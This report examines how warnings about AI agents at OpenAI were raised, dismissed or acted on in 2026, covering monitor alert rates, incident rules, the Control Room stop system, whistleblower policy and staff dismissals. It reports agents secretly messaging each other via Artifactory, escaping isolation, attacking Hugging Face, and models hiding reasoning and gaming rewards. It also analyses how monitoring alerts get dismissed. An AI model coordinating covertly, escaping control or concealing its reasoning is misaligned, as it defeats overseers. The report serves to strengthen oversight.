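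Several differences may explain why these warnings led to a pause. Someone was monitoring the model from the start, and employees who had given it tasks could notice when it did something else. A post on a public website is also hard to dismiss as part of a test. Pausing one limited deployment was probably less disruptive than interrupting a large research programme. OpenAI does not say who raised the alarm, who ordered the pause or how long it took, so readers cannot tell whether the first warning led to the pause or only a later one did.

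OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had begun to restore access several weeks earlier, so the pause almost certainly came before the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew that a persistent model would look for ways around its restrictions, yet the evaluations resumed without monitoring that could have revealed such attempts. The people running them may not have heard about the paused model, or they may have heard and still trusted the sandbox. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused more on employees' coding work than on research.

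### One real alert in 106

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in evaluations. But serious events are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 has a serious problem, and a monitor flags 95% of those runs but also 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 serious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Staff would receive 10,094 alerts, of which about 1 in 106 would be real.

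A responder who handles ten alerts a day would see a real one about every two working weeks. On the other days, the responder would read ten long transcripts, find a harmless explanation for each and close the alerts. There is a 39% chance that none of a hundred consecutive alerts would be serious. Someone who closed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time and would get far more of their other work done.

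Staff may also come to assume that an alert has a familiar, harmless cause. After fifty alerts caused by a hacking test, it is reasonable to guess that the test caused the next one too, but staff may then stop checking. If they eventually read only half of the alerts, chosen at random, they would find about 48 of the 100 serious runs, even though the monitor still flags 95. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings about its training environments, which suggests that this danger is real, though Anthropic did not say how many false alarms those reviewers had seen.

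| Change to the monitor | Serious runs flagged, out of 100 | False alarms per million runs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| It catches every serious run | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| It flags 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1% | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| A second, independent monitor must agree | 90 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Catching the last five serious runs hardly changes the alerts a responder sees, while reducing false alarms helps much more. Adding a second monitor appears to help most, but it would double the number of missed serious runs from five to ten. Two monitors built on similar models would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest.

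Treating alerts from risky work separately also helps. If 1 in 100 runs of a hacking test were serious, about half of the original monitor's alerts from that test would be real, so a responder who knew this would have good reason to read them all. In a shared queue, the same alerts would be mixed with thousands of false alarms from spreadsheet tasks.

These rates are invented, and false alarms alone do not explain the decision on 27 June. The on-call staff read the alert, investigated and found the right cause. If they made a mistake, it was in judging what that cause meant. But a company that responds to a missed warning by generating many more alerts could create a problem with false alarms.

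### Triggers, owners and a 30-minute limit

OpenAI plans to add rules for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for responding to safety incidents. In August it was still developing some of these rules. The table compares its proposals with the events of May to July.

| Remedy | What it might have changed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | The team that saw agents communicating on 26 May would have had to report it | The next incident may involve behaviour that nobody has listed |
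| A list of teams that must take part | Safety and security staff might have discussed the alert of 27 June together | Each team may assume that another will follow it up |
| Clear decision rights | One person or group would have had to approve the restart on 7 July | The person approving it may not know about earlier warnings |
| A pause if staff cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | The run might have stopped on 27 June | Staff may decide that an accurate alert describes normal test activity |

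The severity levels address the most likely cause of the failure. OpenAI's examples include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past a boundary, and the team in May saw signs of at least the first. An employee with such a list would not have to decide alone whether to tell a manager about something odd. The list should also include a general category for behaviour that nobody can explain, since probably nobody would have listed the message board in April.

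OpenAI promises to identify which teams must respond, but it doesn't promise to name a person. If three teams receive a message about Heron's agents leaving notes for each other, the research team may wait for the security team to investigate while the security team waits for an explanation from research. A named owner would have to collect both answers and record what happened next. That person needs a deputy, because problems can arise on weekends, when the owner may be off work.

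It matters as much who can approve restarting work as who can stop it. As far as the public account shows, nobody had to prove on 7 July that the new Artifactory was safe for tests of this kind. OpenAI's proposed rules cover "approving restoration". A useful version would require whoever approves a restart to read every open warning about the same evaluation, including those staff had judged harmless.

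The 30-minute rule is the strongest of the changes because a run stops unless the safety, security and research teams can show that the alert is false. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. In the August documents, OpenAI expects the people it pages to stop the work themselves, although Fortune described the pause as automatic. OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations when nobody responds.

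The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alert. The alert on 27 June was accurate because agents were probing the network, but staff believed the activity was part of a test designed to encourage hacking. If the rule lets staff call such an alert a false positive, the run continues. To prevent this, the rule would have to require staff to determine whether the agents had stayed within the boundaries of the test.

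False alarms can also cause the rule to pause harmless runs. If every alert in the earlier example triggered the 30-minute rule, and staff could rule out 90% of the false ones in time, they would still pause about 1,000 harmless runs along with 95 serious ones. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs, they would pause about 100 harmless ones. OpenAI reserves the rule for the most severe alerts, which should reduce the number of pauses. Researchers who have too many runs paused for no reason may ask for a narrower definition of "severe".

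OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the system's ability to recognise exactly the behaviour seen in this incident, so a fairer test would use failures that the monitor's developers had never seen. A day's notice is also much less than the 46 days between the team's observation in May and the first break-in.

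The changes were soon tested in practice when a model in training got past its isolation on 20 September. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* relays OpenAI's claim that a monitor detected this. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models, so the warning evidently reached people who could act on it. Regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely at the time, so the suspension is only modest evidence of how the company would respond under less scrutiny.

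### Handovers in nine hospitals

None of these rules ensures that the people who deal with one alert know what their colleagues learned from the previous one. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later did not. Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift, and they have better evidence about how to reduce it.

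*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports on a handover method called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for its parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that both doctors can notice a misunderstanding.

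The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the hospitals introduced the programme. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that healthier patients explain the improvement. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

An I-PASS message about the alert of 27 June might have looked like this:

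- **Severity:** serious, because agents that should be isolated are communicating.
- **Summary:** the agents belong to an ExploitGym run and are using Artifactory as a message board.
- **Actions:** the owner of the evaluation explains by Monday how this is possible, and a safety researcher reads the messages.
- **Contingency:** if Artifactory fails or the agents gain new access, stop all ExploitGym runs.
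- **Synthesis:** the person taking over repeats the main points and the condition for stopping.

The contingency would have been the most valuable part, because when Artifactory failed a week later, the next responders would have had an instruction connecting the outage to the earlier alert. They would still have needed to find the message, so it would have had to be attached to the evaluation or the service, not left in one person's inbox.

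There are good reasons not to expect I-PASS to bring a 23% improvement at an AI developer. I-PASS can improve conversations that would have happened anyway, but it does not start them between teams that never talk. A doctor at the end of a shift knows that a handover is due and who will receive it, whereas the team that saw the message board in May had no scheduled recipient. Doctors on a children's ward also share most of their training and vocabulary, while an AI warning may have to pass between a researcher and a security engineer who disagree about what counts as severe.

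The trial also had no separate control group and compared each hospital only with its own past. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Doctors also received training, and senior staff observed their handovers and gave feedback, so a company that copied only the five headings would be testing something much weaker. Hospitals make enough errors for researchers to measure a change within months, but an AI developer would have to measure something more common than disasters, such as how often the next team on call can correctly describe each open warning.

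### What OpenAI required by November

In mid-September, when OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, it was introducing a new way for staff to report safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In its post on safety cases that month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

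By November, any research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a new system that enforces decisions to stop such jobs. Each job has an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After someone orders a stop, the model can continue producing output for that job for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

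Control Room works at a level that all the experiments share, so stopping an experiment does not depend on the research team. Researchers write and frequently change the code for their own experiments, and a stop button in that code might be missing or broken. A monitor can also trigger a stop by itself, and OpenAI checks continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider. In its November policy document, OpenAI said that it now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

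Control Room shortens the time between a decision and its effect. It would have helped on 20 July, when staff were shutting down tests that were already out of control, but would have made little difference on 27 June, when the on-call staff could see the activity and advised against stopping. The requirement for a safety case could matter more in a situation like that of 27 June. If the approved safety case for ExploitGym had stated that agents could not communicate, discovering a message board would have shown that it was wrong, however dangerous the on-call staff thought the activity was. The run would then have lost the basis for its approval, provided that somebody checked the discovery against the safety case.

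Outsiders may find it hard to check whether warnings are now communicated better. ITPro reported that METR is to assess both the alignment and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four outside organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance. Von Arx also said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor could therefore test whether a monitor detects an agent leaving notes for others, but would find it harder to learn what happened after an employee noticed such a note.

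## Disagreement, silence and leaving

An employee who notices something wrong may tell nobody, or may object, lose the argument and leave. A company's post-mortems are unlikely to record a concern that nobody raised, and a disagreement that ends in a departure usually becomes public only when the person who left describes it.

### Why people keep quiet

Suppose an engineer on the research team notices that the reasoning Heron writes out has become shorter and harder to follow. Mentioning it could mean an awkward meeting or a reputation for being difficult. The engineer will speak up if

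p × q × B > c,

where p is the chance that the worry is correct, q is the chance that speaking up would then change anything, B is how much the engineer values preventing the harm, and c is the personal cost. If p is 40%, q is 25% and B is 20, speaking up is worth 2 on average. At a cost of 3, the engineer stays silent.

Fear raises c, a belief that nothing will change lowers q, and doubt about one's own assessment lowers p. A rule against retaliation reduces only c. In this example, either halving c or doubling q would change the engineer's mind. But if staff believe that q is zero, they won't speak up, however strong the protection.

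In interviews for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 34 of 40 employees (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had a concern but felt unable to raise it with a superior. Twelve feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 11 feared damaging a relationship, 10 thought speaking up would be pointless, and nine feared punishment. People could give more than one reason. A policy can forbid demoting someone for speaking up more easily than it can stop colleagues from thinking less of them. The sample was small and none of the interviews concerned AI safety, so the order of the reasons might differ at a frontier developer.

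People in a group can come to doubt that anything is wrong, even when nobody is afraid to speak up. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. At that rate, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups of three, but someone did in only 38%. Each person could see that the others were calm and take this as a sign that the smoke was harmless. Researchers who see the same strange transcript in a chat channel could reassure each other in the same way.

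Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, calls a team psychologically safe if its members share a belief that they can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company through interviews, observation and surveys. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did so performed better. Members' confidence in their team's ability did not predict learning once she accounted for psychological safety. The study could not establish cause and effect, since a team may feel safe because it is doing well. It also measured safety within teams, and members of a safety team who argue freely in their own meetings may still be unwilling to contradict a vice-president.

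Her earlier study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said than Done* (1996), found that units with better leadership and more open relationships had more recorded drug errors. Edmondson attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report errors they might otherwise have hidden. A developer therefore cannot tell from a low number of internal warnings alone whether it has few problems or a staff afraid to report them.

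### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the railways could rely on public money to replace the lost fares.

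The same can happen inside a safety team. Suppose five people are willing to contradict an executive, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular fault in time to object. The chance that at least one of them objects is 83%. If three leave, the chance falls to 51%, even if the company fills their posts with equally skilled people who keep quiet.

Leaving can also inform outsiders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The independent report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face had shaken him, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed "pacing", or slowing frontier development so that safety research could keep up. Both men were under other pressure at the time, so it is uncertain how much the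 resignation influenced them.

Staying does not guarantee influence. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. A safety researcher who opposes every launch could end up in the same position. But if a researcher might leave over a particular decision, executives who would miss that researcher may take the threat seriously.

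### What a concerned employee can do

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, gaps in the launch process and weak monitoring.

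OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and product work, because judging them requires a lot of context. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, staff can go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through its Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

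This review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation, and Compliance may conclude that the company has already made a proper business decision. The review could help the engineer who noticed Heron's shorter reasoning and cannot get an executive's attention. It is less useful to someone whom a well-informed executive has already turned down, unless Compliance takes the matter to the board.

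Someone who reports misconduct to OpenAI should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the company promises only to follow up when the review is over.

The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a person. Staff may go to outside authorities such as regulators, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline without telling OpenAI first. The policy doesn't give them the same freedom to go to journalists or private safety organisations, though an appendix says the law in the European Union may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. The policy's examples of misconduct include using unapproved communication channels and making unauthorised disclosures to third parties.

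California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, adds legal protection. Anthropic has also made its own commitments, which the table takes from the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has since rewritten that policy.

| | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's 2024 commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who works for the company | Staff | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
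| What it covers | Any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| Who receives the report | Managers, Compliance or an outside authority | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report is about that officer | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
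| Follow-up | A message when the review ends | Investigation, and regular updates to the board on serious cases | At large developers, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors |

Anthropic's channel was narrower than OpenAI's because it excluded dangers that broke no rule in the policy. Its officer also helped approve the training and deployment decisions that staff might complain about. However, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, which goes further than a right to contact the authorities.

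SB 53 covers some dangers that aren't illegal. This matters because, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. They cite an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024, partly because the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

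The act's main weakness is its narrow coverage. A tester on the safety team probably qualifies, but a product manager or research engineer who notices a danger may not. Other Californian law protects employees in general if they report a legal violation. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed eligibility. For those it covers, the act makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

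### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. Their dispute with the company is about what staff may tell outside safety researchers and how they may tell them.

On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff questioned the three, among others, and asked to see their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

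| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contacts | Korbak dealt with the investigators as part of his job. Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | The three broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
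| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |
| The leak | None of them was the source | Its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes |
| Safety advocacy | The stated reasons were a pretext | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

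Korbak said he received only a spoken explanation, without details of what he had done or when, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. In a public statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. It praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, and its research leaders agreed with them that developers need to preserve the ability to monitor models. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to reporters.

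Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a rule on communication, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against a critic. The charge of pretext would be much stronger if OpenAI had for years tolerated other staff using Signal with outside researchers and dismissed only outspoken critics, and weak if it had dismissed quieter employees for the same thing. OpenAI's strongest evidence may be the conduct it says the letter leaves out, but nobody outside the company can assess that while it remains private.

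Dismissals can have a chilling effect whoever is right, because remaining staff can react only to what they know. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side, but the inference is reasonable. Someone who cannot tell which message led to a dismissal may stop sending all similar messages, including permitted ones. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples of what staff may share with an outside evaluator and which channels they may use, without discussing the three. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules in their letter.

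On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent a letter asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September, and all three researchers consider it a retreat, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One condition directly affects staff who want to pass on a concern. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless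 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

### Robinson's resignation and the Axios report

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Mint reported that he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He argued that because its leaders had succeeded through extreme confidence, they began with "unimpeded optimism" that they could solve problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to use more of other industries' safety expertise. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

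OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring to catch problems earlier in training, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that last claim. However, a company can stop for a serious fault and still move too fast the rest of the time, as Robinson complained OpenAI did. He was well placed to judge, because system cards draw on material from many teams. The published passages criticise a general attitude and do not identify a particular warning that executives dismissed.

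On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, which relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debate. According to Daily Sabah's summary, their two main worries were that training by reward can teach models to game the reward and get round safeguards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

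Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back releases even if that hurt the company. It had also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. In these answers, neither company disputed that the models are hard to control or said whether it would stop training, as some of the staff wanted.

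Several sources thought that top executives had lost touch with the risks, according to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). Others feared that leaders would put profit before safety. Better information would help only with the first complaint.

### Not heard, rejected or overruled

A concern about risk can fail to change a decision in at least three ways. It may never reach anyone with authority. A decision-maker may hear it but reject it because the evidence seems weak. Or the decision-maker may accept that it could be right but give priority to a deadline, revenue or keeping up with a competitor. One can tell the last two apart by asking whether the decision-maker would have acted without those pressures.

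*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) gives the clearest account of a deadline taking priority over a concern. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no extra security measures afterwards.

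The executives did answer, reportedly giving the schedule as their reason, although The New York Times used the word "ignored". The newspaper viewed messages from the time, which are stronger evidence than a recollection. It did not print the full exchange, so the executives may also have given a technical reason for thinking the monitoring adequate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. That doesn't answer the allegation, because these two employees had already reached top executives.

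| Concern | Best description | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board, June 2026 | Not heard by the leaders who handled the July incident | The on-call staff had heard it and judged it harmless |
| Monitoring of tests, before July 2026 | Heard but overruled by a deadline | The full emails are not public |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o, 2025 | Heard and rejected as too subjective | The wish to launch may have influenced that judgement |
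| Leike's requests for computing power | Heard but overruled by other uses for the chips | Other teams may have gone short too |
| The three researchers on models that hide their reasoning | Heard, and accepted in words | OpenAI has not shown what it would give up |
| Robinson on OpenAI's pace | Heard and rejected, if leaders sincerely expect to fix problems later | He may never have put the full criticism to them |
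| The staff who spoke to Axios | Heard at both companies, at least in part | Sources differ on what executives understand |

The California Attorney General alleges more than one of these failures in his complaint against OpenAI. He claims that the company "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards and continued testing despite evidence that its security was insufficient, which would mean that executives heard the warnings and overruled them. He also alleges that the company missed warning signs, which may mean that a concern never reached executives. OpenAI answered that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct the problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No press report has fully established what executives knew, but internal messages could show it if the case goes to trial.

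Most of the concerns in the table reached someone senior. The table may overstate how often warnings reach senior people, because a concern that nobody heard rarely becomes a news story. The message board, for example, is public only because the attack led to an investigation.

### How far to trust people who leave

People who leave and speak publicly are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 think it is careless. In one year, 10% of those 200 leave and publicly criticize it, while 0.5% of the other 800 leave and publicly defend it. The public would hear from 20 critics and four defenders, so critics would make up 83% of those speaking publicly, compared with 20% of staff.

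People who leave may remember events in a way that justifies their decision, and some join a competitor, which may give them a reason to criticize their former employer. Other pressures discourage criticism. Current staff own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. A confidentiality agreement may make a critic leave out the strongest evidence, so a vague accusation may still be well founded.

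Statements from before a dispute avoid some of these problems. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Korbak wrote while still at OpenAI that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post supports both sides a little, since criticism was evidently possible at the time, as OpenAI says, and Korbak valued the openness that he now believes is disappearing.

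Petitions can show how common a worry is among people who stay. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition for pacing AI development. Wang guessed that all its signatories made up 8–10% of staff at frontier developers. The petition is better evidence of widespread worry than a handful of resignations, though it concerned the speed of the whole industry, not how any company treats internal warnings. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, or kept quiet for the reasons Milliken and colleagues found.

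Specific claims are easier to trust than general ones, whoever makes them, because they can be checked. For example, someone with access to the emails can check whether two employees wrote to executives about monitoring and what reply they got. A general claim such as "the culture is broken" is harder to verify, but it may become more credible if several people who worked in different teams and left at different times independently describe the same habits.

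### Training people to speak up

Airlines began training crews to speak up after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the danger. In December 1978 a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a fault in the landing gear. The other crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but did not press the point, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews, and teach the other crew members to be assertive.

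Airlines developed this into crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question each other and divide work. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of such programmes. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards, but the evidence did not show whether it made flying safer. Fatal accidents are too rare to compare easily, and aircraft improved over the same period.

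In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily and colleagues studied 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Surgical staff at 74 of them had learned to challenge each other when they saw a risk and to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. The surgical death rate fell by 18% at these hospitals and by 7% at the 34 that had not yet received the training. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme combined speaking up with checklists, so it isn't clear which part helped. The training also required about two months of preparation and a year of follow-up coaching.

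A short course may achieve much less. Raemer and colleagues (2016) put 71 practising anaesthetists through a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions, and randomly assigned them to take a workshop on speaking up either beforehand or afterwards. Those who had already taken the workshop were no more likely to object effectively. The participants were experienced doctors, who may have had settled habits or good reasons to defer to a surgeon.

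An AI developer should therefore expect little from an afternoon training course. The veterans' hospitals changed what happened before every operation, so staff had a regular chance to raise doubts. The nearest equivalent for Heron would be a meeting before each training run or release, at which the most senior person asks each team what would make it stop and speaks last. This helps staff who are afraid or unsure, because nobody has to interrupt. It does not remove the pressure of a launch date, so it would not have helped the two employees who had already written to OpenAI's executives.

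A developer could measure the effect by planting a harmless but visible fault in a test report and recording how many readers mention it, whom they tell, and how long a report of it takes to reach someone who could stop the run.
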